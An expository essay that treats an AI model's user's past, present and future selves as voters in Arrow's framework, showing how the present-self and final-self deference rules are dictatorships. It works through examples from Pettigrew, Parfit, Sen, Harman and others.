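# Should an assistant obey the user's present self or final self? Both rules as dictatorships in Arrow's sense

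## Treating one user's past, present and future selves as voters

A deference rule determines which preferences an assistant acts on when its user's preferences change over time. A self is the user at one time, with the preferences they have then. Under the present-self rule, the assistant does what the user wants at the time of the decision, and under the final-self rule, it does what the user will end up wanting. Each rule resembles a voting system in which one voter decides every outcome. The economist Kenneth Arrow called such a system dictatorial in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), and one of his conditions on any acceptable way of combining people's preferences was that there be no dictator.

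In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes a man called Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. The decision is binding. Fernando likes the idea now, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Suppose an assistant manages his finances and receives the offer. Telling it to do what Fernando wants doesn't settle whether it should accept, because his preference will change. The assistant accepts under the present-self rule and declines under the final-self rule.

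A user's past preferences can also conflict with her present ones. Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, wanted for years to play in a band but has since given up that ambition completely and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. An assistant that followed the preference she held for most of her life would accept the friends' invitation.

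### Orderings, profiles and aggregation rules

Arrow's framework starts from each voter's preference ordering, which ranks the options from better to worse, possibly with ties. The notation x Rᵢ y means that voter i finds x at least as good as y. An ordering must cover every pair of options, so that x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x or both, and it must be transitive, so that x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z together imply x Rᵢ z. If x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not, the voter strictly prefers x to y, written x Pᵢ y. If both hold, the voter is indifferent between x and y.

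An ordering doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Someone who would give up a year's pay to have x rather than y ranks them the same way as someone who only slightly prefers x. Arrow left out strength of preference deliberately, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

A profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ lists each voter's ordering of the same options. Three options allow 13 orderings if ties count, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. An aggregation rule (Arrow's term is "social welfare function") is a function f that takes a profile and returns one ranking R for the group. Arrow asked which of these functions behave acceptably across all possible profiles.

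Majority voting on each pair of options is the obvious candidate, and it runs into a difficulty that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The difficulty arises just as easily inside one life. Take a user who could train as a librarian, a park ranger or a police officer, and whose selves rank the three careers like this, best first:

- past self: librarian, ranger, police officer
- present self: ranger, police officer, librarian
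- future self: police officer, librarian, ranger

The past and future selves prefer librarian to ranger. The past and present selves prefer ranger to police officer. The present and future selves prefer police officer to librarian, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. Whichever career the assistant picks, two of the three selves would prefer the same alternative.

### Arrow's conditions and the theorem

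Before Arrow, writers on voting mostly studied the defects of particular methods. Arrow instead listed properties that a good method ought to have and asked which methods have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the now standard form, which has five properties. Here R is the ranking that f returns and P is its strict part.

- Unrestricted domain: f returns an answer for every possible profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of orderings of the options.
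- Social ordering: for every profile, R is itself an ordering, so it covers every pair and never runs in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it strictly higher. If x Pᵢ y for all i, then x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. If ⟨Rᵢ⟩ and ⟨R*ᵢ⟩ agree about x and y for every i, then f⟨Rᵢ⟩ and f⟨R*ᵢ⟩ agree about x and y.
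- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter d such that, in every profile and for all x and y, x P_d y implies x P y.

Arrow's 1950 list of conditions was slightly different. Instead of weak Pareto, he required that an option never fall in the collective ranking because a voter ranks it higher, and that no collective ranking of two options be fixed regardless of what voters prefer. He derived weak Pareto from these two conditions and independence. He restated the conditions in 1963.

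Independence is the hardest of the five conditions to grasp from its definition. In the earlier example, the selves might have ranked the three careers differently. The past self might have ranked them ranger, librarian, police officer; the present self, police officer, librarian, ranger; and the future self, ranger, police officer, librarian. The ranger has moved in all three lists, but the past self still prefers librarian to police officer, and the other two still prefer police officer to librarian. A rule that meets the condition must therefore rank librarian and police officer the same way in both cases, wherever each self places ranger.

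A voter is a dictator in Arrow's sense if the group ranking matches that voter's preference whenever the preference is strict. The dictator need not give orders or even know that the rule exists. Other voters can still affect the ranking where the dictator is indifferent.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions, so any rule that meets the four other than non-dictatorship has a dictator. The theorem does not hold for two options, where majority voting among three voters meets all five conditions. It therefore does not apply to Fernando's yes-or-no decision, but a rule for making that decision can still violate non-dictatorship.

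### From voters to selves

Replacing voters with selves changes the interpretation of each part of the framework and leaves the mathematics alone.

| In Arrow's problem | In the assistant's problem |
|---|---|
| Voter | Self: the user at one time, with the preferences they have then |
| Alternatives, such as candidates or policies | Courses of action open to the assistant |
| Profile: one ordering for each voter | Profile: one ordering for each self |
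| Social welfare function | Deference rule |
| Social ordering | The ordering the assistant acts on |
| Dictator | A self whose strict preferences the rule follows in every possible profile |

Arrow's theorem is about lists of orderings and functions on those lists, so it holds whatever the lists stand for. Treating a user's selves as voters can affect only the arguments for imposing each condition, and those arguments have to be made again for selves.

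The case for the unrestricted domain condition carries over fairly well. Arrow required it because society chooses its rule before it knows what people's tastes will be. Someone designing an assistant for many users is in much the same position. They write one deference rule, and it has to work for people who grow more cautious as they age, people who grow less cautious, people who have sudden conversions, and people whose lives change very little. If the designer knew that users' preferences only ever shift in certain ways, a narrower condition would be enough.

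The list of voters is harder to specify. Arrow took the number of people as fixed before anyone asks what they prefer, but which future selves a user comes to have can depend on what the assistant does. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer, and she expects that police work would lead her to value conformity more than she does now. The self who has spent ten years in the police will exist only if she chooses that career. Pettigrew begins with a fixed group, as Arrow did, and then allows for several possible groups, each containing the same past and present selves but different future ones. Stating Arrow's conditions exactly requires a settled list of voters. This complicates the final-self rule, because "what the user will end up wanting" may have no single answer until the assistant has acted.

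The assistant has to find out each self's ordering, because selves don't cast ballots. It consults records for past selves, asks the present self, and predicts the orderings of future selves. Arrow's framework takes these orderings as given, so even a deference rule that met all of his conditions could serve a user badly if it relied on poor predictions.

### Earlier uses of the theorem within one person

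Economists began to apply Arrow's result to single individuals within a few years of its publication, though at first the "voters" were not selves at different times. Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used criteria instead. Experimenters had found that people who compare options two at a time often give circular answers, and May explained this as an instance of the voting paradox. A person who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria will sometimes prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even though each criterion alone ranks the options consistently.

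Kelsey (1986) also wrote about the competing parts of a person, calling them "objectives", and Steedman and Krause (1986) wrote about Arrow's theorem and the individual decision-taker in Jon Elster's collection *The Multiple Self*. In the later paper *Plural identities and preference formation*, Binder let the parts be identities, values or judgements that leave some pairs of options unranked, and found that one part still dictates the result under a slightly modified version of Arrow's conditions. Requiring some minimal consistency among the identities made it possible to avoid this.

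In this work the parts of the person exist side by side, and that gave the philosopher Susan Hurley an objection to it. She considered deliberation in which the criteria are moral values and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argued that a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. If she is right, it makes no sense to require a procedure that works for every possible set of rankings, and Arrow's theorem does not hold without that requirement, called unrestricted domain. Whether or not the objection succeeds against May, it has much less force when the voters are selves. Blandine at twenty could have preferred physics, and the next user's present self may have preferences quite unlike hers. Binder defends the condition on similar grounds, since the procedure is supposed to work for people whose inner make-up differs.

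Later work moved from simultaneous criteria to successive selves. In *Rationality and time*, Heilmann (2010) modelled a decision-maker as a series of distinct but interconnected temporal selves, which allowed him to drop the assumption that a rational agent stays the same over time. The philosopher Hedden went further in *Time-slice rationality*. He held that, for purposes of rational evaluation, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two different people. Anyone who accepts this can treat a user's selves as voters almost literally. But the model does not depend on Hedden's view. One can study rules for combining a user's successive orderings while holding that they all belong to a single person in the fullest sense, and that this affects which rule is right.

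Pettigrew then asked how plausible each of Arrow's conditions is when the individuals are a single person's past, present and possible future selves. He thought independence "not very plausible" but found the ban on a dictator plausible. In Aneri's case, he argued, the right answer must depend on how well each career fits the values she would hold in it, and a rule that makes one of her selves a dictator cannot take that into account. His own solution replaces orderings with utilities, which, unlike orderings, record strength of preference, and takes a weighted average of them across selves.

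Pettigrew's verdict on dictators is far from settled. The economist Ivan Mitrouchev and the philosopher Valerio Buonomo observe that multiple selves are now a conventional assumption in behavioural welfare economics, the branch of economics that tries to judge people's well-being when their choices are inconsistent. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics* (2023), they treat it as an important question which self has normative authority over the others. That question leaves open the possibility that one self does, which Arrow's condition against dictators rules out from the start.

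### The two rules

With the earlier career profile, an assistant following the present-self rule ranks ranger first, then police officer, then librarian. It puts ranger above librarian even though the past and future selves both prefer librarian. If the future self is the user's final self, an assistant following the final-self rule ranks police officer first, then librarian, then ranger. It puts police officer above ranger, although the past and present selves both prefer ranger.

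Each of these rules copies one self's ordering in every profile, so each violates non-dictatorship. A single profile would not be enough to show this, since any voter may be on the winning side once. Both rules meet Arrow's other four conditions. The result is always an ordering, and each rule produces one for every profile. If all the selves prefer one option to another, so does the copied self, and its ranking of two options does not depend on how anyone ranks a third.

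Arrow described his conditions as value judgments that "could be called into question", and he was writing about citizens. Present-self deference and final-self deference both break one of these conditions, non-dictatorship. That may be a fault in the two rules that a designer should go to some trouble to avoid. Or a condition meant to protect people from one another may not belong in a rule for serving one person over time.

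## How to test whether a rule makes one self a dictator

To test whether a self is a dictator, we look at the profiles in which it strictly prefers an option x to another option y and every other self strictly prefers y to x. The self is a dictator if the rule ranks x above y in every such profile, for every pair of options. A single such profile in which the rule doesn't rank x above y shows that the self isn't a dictator. A rule has no dictator if there is at least one such counterexample for each self. The test is the same whether a designer wrote the rule or a training objective produced it.

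A dictator must get its way in every profile, including those where some of the other selves agree with it. Arrow's 1950 proof explains why it is usually enough to check the profiles where all the others disagree. Suppose the rule follows the present self in those profiles, and take any profile in which the present self prefers x to y. If we move x to the bottom of every other self's ordering and change nothing else, all the others now prefer y to x, so the rule ranks x above y. Moving x back to its original positions can only raise it, so the rule should still rank x above y. A self that gets its way when all the others disagree therefore also gets its way when some of them agree.

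This argument assumes that moving an option up in one self's ranking never moves it down in the final ranking. Some odd rules violate this assumption. One such rule follows the present self unless all the selves agree, in which case it does the opposite of what they prefer. Under that rule, the present self wins whenever all the other selves disagree with it, but it still isn't a dictator.

If a rule meets Arrow's other four conditions, a designer can show that one self is a dictator by finding a single case in which that self's preference prevails over the opposite preference of every other self. Suppose the rule once ranks x above y when the present self prefers x and every other self prefers y. By independence, it must rank x above y whenever the selves divide in the same way. Now suppose the present self ranks three options x, y, z and all the others rank them y, z, x. The rule ranks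 x above y, because the selves divide over that pair as before, and y above z by weak Pareto, because every self does. Since the result has to be an ordering, the rule also ranks x above z, although only the present self prefers x to z. Arrow used steps like these, for two individuals, to move from one pair of options to the next until he had shown that one person's preferences settled every pair.

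### A diet assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan her meals. It can put her on a strict diet, a moderate diet or none. She was enthusiastic when she set the assistant up, she is sick of dieting today, and the assistant predicts correctly that in a few months she will favour moderation. Her selves rank the options like this, best first:

- earlier self: strict, moderate, none
- present self: none, moderate, strict
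- later self: moderate, strict, none

Under the initial-self rule, the assistant keeps following the preferences the user had at the start, so it chooses the strict diet. Under the present-self rule it chooses no diet, and under the final-self rule it chooses the moderate one.

Borda scoring takes all three orderings into account. With three options, each self gives 3 points to its favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, and the rule ranks the options by their totals. The strict diet gets 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 points, the moderate diet 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and no diet 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

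Borda scoring therefore ranks the options moderate, strict, none, which is the later self's ordering. Majority voting on each pair gives the same ranking. Someone who saw only this decision couldn't tell whether the assistant was using the final-self rule, Borda scoring or majority voting, even though only the final-self rule has a dictator.

A different profile distinguishes Borda scoring from the final-self rule. Suppose one self ranks the options none, moderate, strict, and the two others rank them strict, moderate, none. Borda scoring gives the strict diet 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 points, the moderate diet 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and no diet 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which reverses the lone self's ranking of every pair. Borda scoring treats all selves alike, so the same would happen whichever self was outnumbered, and none of the three is a dictator. Under the final-self rule, if the final self held the lone self's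 ranking, it would still get its first choice, no diet.

A self can prevail when the others rank the options in exactly the opposite order, yet lose when they rank them another way. Suppose the designer counts the present self's points three times. In the profile just described, with the present self as the loner, the no-diet option gets 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 points, the moderate diet 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 and the strict diet 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which matches the present self's ordering. But if the two others rank the options moderate, strict, none, the moderate diet gets 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 points and beats the no-diet option, which still has 11, so the present self isn't a dictator despite its extra influence.

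If the present self's points count five times, it wins that profile too, by 17 to 16. It then wins every profile, because its strict preference between two options separates them by at least 5 points, and the two other selves can close the gap by at most 2 points each. A rule can add up every self's points and still have a dictator, which the designer would notice only by looking for the worst case.

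Borda scoring also shows why the shortcut works only for some rules. Borda scoring fails independence, so it proves little when one self wins a pair against all the others. With fasting added as a fourth option, points run from 4 to 1. The present self ranks the options no diet, moderate, strict, fasting, and the two other selves rank them moderate, strict, fasting, no diet. The option "no diet" gets 6 points and fasting gets 5, so the present self wins that pair alone. But the present self also prefers "no diet" to the moderate diet, and it loses that pair because the moderate diet gets 11 points.

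In the diet example the assistant knows the later self's ordering, but Pettigrew adapts Borda scoring to people who don't know which future self they will become. He imagines someone choosing among five careers. Their current self ranks police officer first and librarian second. Two future selves are equally likely, and both rank librarian first, but one ranks police officer second and the other ranks it third. For each possible future, Pettigrew averages the current self's points with the future self's, then takes the expected value. Police officer scores 4.5 in one future and 4 in the other, for an expected score of 4.25. Librarian scores 4.5 in both, so it wins, and the current self doesn't get its first choice when both possible future selves disagree with it.

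That self could make police officer win by changing its own ordering. If it came to rank librarian last, librarian would drop to 3 points. Pettigrew isn't much troubled by this, since people can't easily talk themselves into hating a career and his method uses the selves' true orderings rather than reported ones. An assistant has less protection because it relies partly on what its user tells it, and she could falsely claim to hate the idea of being a librarian. But exaggerating gives a self only limited influence. If two of three selves rank the diets strict, moderate, none, the strict diet gets at least 7 points and the option of no diet gets at most 5, whatever the third self reports.

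### Outcomes and the range of profiles

Dictatorship is a property of the rule, so one profile of the selves' preferences isn't enough to establish it. The economist Aanund Hylland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a perfectly democratic procedure can leave one person on the winning side of every issue. If a user's present self has always got what it wanted, the assistant may be obeying that self, or her other selves may have happened to agree with it.

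Checking many profiles doesn't help if they are all of a special kind. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Zelig, a man with no preferences of his own who adopts those of whoever is sitting nearest. He joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Because someone else always shares his preferences, he is always in the majority, so whenever he strictly prefers one option to another, the committee does too. By Arrow's definition he is a dictator, even though he only copies others.

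A user's present self can be in Zelig's position. A designer might assume that tastes drift steadily in one direction, so that on any two options the present self agrees with the earlier self, the later self or both. For instance, the earlier self ranks the diets strict, moderate, none, the later self ranks them none, moderate, strict, and the present self, partway between them, ranks them moderate, strict, none. Majority voting also gives moderate, strict, none. If every profile the designer allows is like this, majority voting always follows the present self's strict preferences, so the present self counts as its dictator. No allowed profile sets the present self against both others, so none can show majority voting overruling it.

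For that reason the test should include every possible profile, even those users rarely have. If a user has three selves and her preferences only drift in one direction, the present-self rule and majority voting agree wherever the present self has a strict preference. They disagree when her present preference differs from both what she wanted before and what she will want later, as with the dieter who today prefers no diet to a strict one.

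### Two definitions of a dictator

Arrow and Pettigrew define dictators slightly differently. Arrow requires only that the rule follow the dictator's strict preferences. For Pettigrew, the dictator's ordering R_d and the rule's ranking R have to be identical, so that in every profile and for all x and y,

x R_d y if and only if x R y.

Arrow's and Pettigrew's definitions give different results when a self is sometimes indifferent. Suppose the present self likes no diet and the moderate diet equally and puts the strict diet last, while the later self still ranks the diets moderate, strict, none. An assistant that follows the present self and lets the later self break ties would rank them moderate, none, strict. Whenever the present self prefers one option to another, this rule ranks them the same way, so the present self is a dictator by Arrow's definition. It isn't one by Pettigrew's, because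 the rule ranks the moderate diet above no diet, and the present self leaves those two tied.

*Plural identities and preference formation* describes the general form of such rules, which it calls lexicographic. The first part of a person decides wherever it has a preference. Where it has none, the second part decides, and so on. When the parts are selves, the designer would choose their order.

Arrow's theorem depends on his own definition of a dictator. The tie-breaking rule meets his other four conditions, for much the same reasons as the plain present-self rule, yet no self's ordering is identical to the result in every profile. If a dictator had to be a self whose ordering was always identical to the result, this rule would meet all five conditions, and the theorem that Pettigrew states would be false. The two definitions agree only when the selves are never indifferent.

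A designer has another reason to use Arrow's definition. Under the tie-breaking rule, the later self affects the decision only when the present self has no preference. If the dieter even slightly prefers to eat what she likes today, the assistant gives no weight to what she will want later, however strongly.

### What "now" means over a lifetime

A user may keep an assistant for years, and "what the user wants now" refers to a different self at each decision. The initial-self and final-self rules give the same self authority throughout, but under the present-self rule, the self in charge in March has no authority in June. The present-self rule makes the present self a dictator over any one decision. Over a whole life, however, the options are complete plans covering every moment, and under this rule no self decides the whole plan.

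Take three successive selves, each of which can work or rest. A self gains 3 points from its own rest and 2 points from each other self's work. The points measure how well the self achieves its aims, and each self prefers plans that give it more of them. Writing W for work and R for rest, RWW is the plan in which the first self rests and the second and third work. The points for four of the eight plans are:

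| Plan | First self | Second self | Third self |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| RWW | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| RRW | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| RRR | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each self gets 3 more points by resting, whatever the other selves do. An assistant that follows the present self at each moment therefore carries out RRR.

The first self isn't a dictator over plans, because it prefers RWW to RRR, both other selves prefer RRR to RWW, and the user ends up with RRR. The same reasoning applies to the second and third selves, whose favourite plans are WRW and WWR. But moment-by-moment deference delivers RRR even though WWW was available and would have given each self 4 points instead of 3. Weak Pareto requires a rule to rank WWW above RRR.

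Putting the same self in charge of all three decisions avoids this particular failure. If the first self were in charge, the result would be RWW, and if the third self were, it would be WWR. Each plan leaves two selves with only 2 points, but no other plan would be better for everyone, because the self in charge already has its favourite.

Derek Parfit called cases like this "intertemporal dilemmas" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). They concern the Present-aim Theory, on which each person should do whatever best achieves their present aims. His example was his own untidiness. At each moment he achieved more of his present aims by not wasting energy on tidying up. But as the mess accumulated, he achieved less at each later time, and it could also frustrate the aims he had at the start.

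The failure of weak Pareto depends on the first self gaining from the later selves' work. Without that gain, the first self would get 0 points from WWW and 3 from RRR, and the selves would no longer be unanimous. In many real cases, work benefits only later selves. The first self gains from later work only if it has aims that reach beyond its own time, such as finishing a book it has started. Such aims are common, but a designer can't assume that every case of short-sightedness leaves all of a user's selves worse off.

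The selves in the example also care only about their own points. When a self rests, it gains 3 points and the others lose 4 in total. A present self would choose to work if it gave the others' points more than three-quarters of the weight it gave its own. Parfit therefore expected these dilemmas to be most common for people who care less about their further future.

Parfit didn't think they refuted the Present-aim Theory. The theory is about what a person has reason to do at each time, and at each time, following it is the best way to achieve the person's aims. It isn't meant to succeed over a lifetime. Parfit added that anyone who objects to this has to explain why pursuing one's own interest is any better, since self-interested people can also make everyone in their group worse off.

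This defence works less well for a deference rule. A designer usually chooses one rule for all the decisions an assistant will make, which is closer to another case Parfit considered, in which self-interested people choose a shared code of conduct to teach in schools. He answered that they should choose some version of morality, not self-interest. The three selves would be in a similar position if they had to choose one rule for the whole sequence. Deferring to the present self at each moment would give each of them 3 points, and a rule that made them all work would give each of them 4. All three would therefore reject the present-self rule, although each would still prefer to rest when its own turn came.

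### Sen's Paretian liberal

The conflict between giving each self its own moment and respecting unanimous preferences is an instance of a more general result. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) started from the idea that some matters are a person's own business. You should decide whether your walls are white or whether you sleep on your back, even if all your neighbours disagree with your choice. Sen proved that even a very weak form of this idea conflicts with weak Pareto when people can have any preferences at all. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes the result as an inconsistency between universal domain, freedom and the weak Pareto principle, a list that doesn't include independence.

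Suppose each self has the final say between any two plans that differ only in what happens at its own moment. The first self decides between WWW and RWW and prefers RWW by 7 points to 4. The second self decides between RWW and RRW and prefers RRW by 5 to 2. The third self decides between RRW and RRR and prefers RRR by 3 to 0. So RRR ranks above RRW, which ranks above RWW, which ranks above WWW. But every self prefers WWW to RRR, so weak Pareto ranks WWW above RRR, which makes the ranking circular. No deference rule that returns an ordering for every profile can therefore give each self this authority and also satisfy weak Pareto.

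In Sen's examples, one might save individual freedom by ignoring some of the preferences. It is hard to see why the neighbours' views about how you sleep should count. Arrow recognised the intuition that people's preferences about things that are none of their business should be irrelevant, but he thought that deciding which preferences those are was itself a value judgment. The answer is less obvious for selves than for neighbours, because a later self has a stake in whether the user works today, since it lives with the result. Most decisions that an assistant makes for its user will affect her later, so few of them are the present self's business alone in the way that the colour of your walls is yours.

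People in Sen's situation can sometimes make a deal in which each gives up a little freedom if the others do the same. Successive selves can't negotiate because they never meet. An assistant could substitute for such a deal by holding its user to an agreed plan, but it would have to refuse what she wants at the moment.

### An ideal self outside the profile

The idealised-self rule tells the assistant to do what the user would want under ideal reflection, whether or not she ever reaches that state. A dictator has to be one of the voters, which here are the user's past, present and future selves. If she never reflects ideally, her idealised self isn't among them and has no ordering in the profile. It therefore can't be a dictator, even though the rule seems to put one self in charge, much as the final-self rule does.

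Suppose the designer believes that anyone who thought carefully enough would rank the diets moderate, strict, none, and the assistant acts on this ranking for every user. If the earlier, present and later selves all rank no diet first, the assistant still plans moderate meals. None of the selves is a dictator, because the assistant ranks a moderate diet above no diet when each of them prefers the reverse. For the same reason, the rule fails weak Pareto.

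Arrow called a rule "imposed" if there are two options x and y such that it never ranks y above x, whatever the voters prefer. In the extreme case, the rule returns the same ranking for every set of voter preferences. Arrow compared this to the Platonic belief in a social good that exists independently of anyone's desires. He observed that people had used this philosophy to justify rule by religious or secular elites, though he added that it didn't have to lead there. In 1950 he concluded that, if people's utilities can't be compared, the only satisfactory methods for combining a wide range of preferences are "either imposed or dictatorial".

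*Plural identities and preference formation* uses the word "imposed" differently. It calls a procedure imposed if a part of the person prevails whenever that part has a preference, which is close to what Arrow meant by a dictatorship.

An idealised-self rule is not imposed when the idealised self is also one of the person's actual selves. Pettigrew considers a rule that follows a person's "best" self, the one at the height of their intellectual and moral powers. If the user will reach that height at sixty, her sixty-year-old self is in the profile, and a rule that always follows that self makes it a dictator.

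The ideal ranking can also depend on what the user actually wants. Parfit describes a version of the Present-aim Theory, the Deliberative Theory, which appeals to the aims a person would have now if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Suppose the selves of two users all rank the strict diet first, the moderate diet second and no diet last. One user wants the strict diet only because she wrongly believes that it will cure her migraines, and the other enjoys the discipline. If both knew the facts, the first might switch to the moderate diet and the second might not. In that case their ideal rankings differ even though their profiles are identical, so no function of the profile alone can produce both rankings. To apply the dictator test to such a rule, one has to vary the users' orderings while holding their beliefs and reasons fixed.

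The table classifies the rules, assuming at least three options and allowing every possible profile.

| Rule | Dictator by Arrow's definition | Dictator by Pettigrew's definition | Other Arrow condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-self rule | Initial self | Initial self | None |
| Present-self rule, one decision | Present self | Present self | None |
| Present-self rule with later selves breaking ties, one decision | Present self | None | None |
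| Present-self rule at every moment, judged over whole plans | None | None | Weak Pareto |
| Final-self rule | Final self | Final self | None |
| Idealised-self rule with one fixed ranking for everyone | None | None | Weak Pareto |
| Idealised-self rule that follows a self the user really becomes | That self | That self | None |
| Majority voting on each pair, three selves | None | None | Social ordering |
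| Borda scoring | None | None | Independence |
| Borda scoring with the present self's points counted five times, three selves and three options | Present self | None | Independence |

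## Following what the user will end up wanting

The final-self rule makes the final self a dictator, but "final" could refer to at least three selves: the last self in the user's life, the self after the assistant has acted, or the self whose preferences have settled after reflection.

Suppose a user receives a job offer from abroad that her assistant must answer. If she goes, she will be homesick for the first month and wish she had stayed. After five years and a lot of thought, she will prefer having moved, and she will hold that view for decades. In the last weeks of her life, ill and missing her sister, she will again wish she had never left. The assistant should accept the job if her final self is the one whose view has settled. It should decline if her final self is the one at the end of her life, or the one a month after the move.

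The user's last self is easy to identify, but she has almost no time left to live with the result, and her wish overrides decades in which she wanted the opposite. "The self after the assistant has acted" is undefined until the designer picks a date. Settled preferences seem a better guide, but some people's preferences never settle. The user also has to actually reach this state, because an assistant that follows the conclusions of reflection she never carries out is using the idealised-self rule. Most philosophical work on later preferences concerns a self some time after the choice, once any new preferences have had time to form.

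### Why later selves might deserve authority

Later selves often know more. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. People also reason this way about larger choices, such as whether to take a highly paid job that would leave them little time with their families.

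Harman compares this reasoning with a principle about beliefs. Some philosophers think that if you expect to hold a belief later, reasonably and on evidence at least as good as you have now, you should already hold it. They reason that your later self is like an expert whose opinion you know in advance. The same principle can seem plausible for preferences.

Later selves also live with the results, and they have often corrected an earlier mistake. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) imagines Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving. Some vivid warnings persuade him to stop, and afterwards he can't understand why anyone would do something so dangerous. An assistant that obeyed the earlier Jonathan would keep connecting his calls while he drove.

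Subjectivism bases a person's reasons on her desires, and Parfit thought one of its weaknesses was that it couldn't explain why future reasons seem to have authority now. Yonatan Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, since future reasons sometimes do have authority in present deliberation. But a rule that obeys the final self in every profile requires future reasons to always have authority and to outweigh everything else.

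Harman's view doesn't support such a strong claim. Working on the paper was the better choice, which explains both why she should do it and why she would be glad the next day. Her expected gladness was therefore only evidence that she should work, and such evidence can mislead. She imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices while leaving her happy with them. An assistant following the final-self rule would give her the drug, because she would end up glad she had taken it.

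A defender of the rule could reply that satisfying people's desires makes their lives go well, so later gladness is more than evidence. Harman acknowledges that some theories of well-being imply this. But such a theory gives no reason to count only the final desires, since earlier ones are desires too.

Some of the most persuasive cases also involve little conflict between selves. Sunstein describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started and who quits after the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. Ted is glad afterwards, but he already wanted to stop. Such cases may be common. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, which he calls a preliminary test, 70 per cent said they had a self-control issue. An assistant could help people like Ted without giving their later selves authority over their present ones.

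### When the choice determines the judge

The final self is an unusual dictator because, as in Aneri's choice of career, its preferences can depend on what the assistant does.

An option is self-endorsed if the self who results from choosing it prefers it to the alternatives. For two options a and b, x P_a y means that the self who results from choosing a strictly prefers x to y. Then a is self-endorsed if a P_a b, and b is self-endorsed if b P_b a. If the final self will have the same strict preference whichever option the assistant chooses, exactly one of the two is self-endorsed. For example, Fernando will want to leave his pension money to his children whether or not he joins the charity scheme, so only declining to join is self-endorsed. But when the choice affects the preference, both options or neither may be self-endorsed.

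Two of Pettigrew's cases illustrate these possibilities. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and the book would fall short of the new ones. She will regret writing it if she does, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and her child won't face this risk. She strongly prefers to wait. But she would come to love whichever child she had, and would then prefer having had that child to having had a different one.

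| Person and option | What the resulting self prefers | Self-endorsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheragh writes the novel | Not having written it | No |
| Cheragh doesn't write the novel | Having written it | No |
| Deborah conceives now | Having conceived now | Yes |
| Deborah waits three months | Having waited | Yes |

The final-self rule gives Cheragh's assistant no answer, because Cheragh's final self will object to either choice. If Deborah's assistant can book her a fertility clinic appointment for this week or for three months' time, the rule allows both, because either booking would lead to a mother who approves of it. By choosing the booking, the assistant also chooses which final self will judge it, so the final self's authority doesn't constrain the assistant.

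Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, considers people who choose on someone else's behalf, as parents do for their children. She retells a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it, but Howard doesn't think this justifies what the father did. She thinks someone's future attitudes can help to justify a choice only if we consider the attitudes they would have in all the relevant possible futures. A son with healthy legs would probably have been glad of them. If so, he would have endorsed either choice, and something besides his endorsement has to decide between them.

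An assistant that predicted final preferences from the reports of people who had already made the choice could easily overlook this. L. A. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done so, and they tell you it is wonderful. Their reports suggest that becoming a vampire is self-endorsed, but they don't show that staying human isn't. Parenthood raises a similar problem. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on others' testimony, but considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist.

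### Harman and Pettigrew on later gladness

Harman (2009) asks why "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning supports spending her evening writing but fails in other cases. In one of these, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking about having a baby. The girl knows she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited, yet she should wait. Harman doesn't think the girl's later preference would be mistaken, because it can be reasonable to be glad that someone you love exists even if you recognise that your life would have gone better otherwise.

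Harman uses the case to reject a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse at judging facts and values then, you should have that preference now. She argues that what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, and the mother loves a child the girl doesn't yet have. Beliefs are different because they aim at the truth, which doesn't change when our attachments do.

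The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child later, so her later gladness can't prove that she should have a baby now. It might still suggest that both choices are reasonable, but Harman rejects that too, because having the baby now would make the girl's life go much worse.

Choosing whatever the person would be gladder about doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. If she had the child, she would find it unbearable to think of the child not existing. If she didn't, she would be less intensely glad of her decision, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does.

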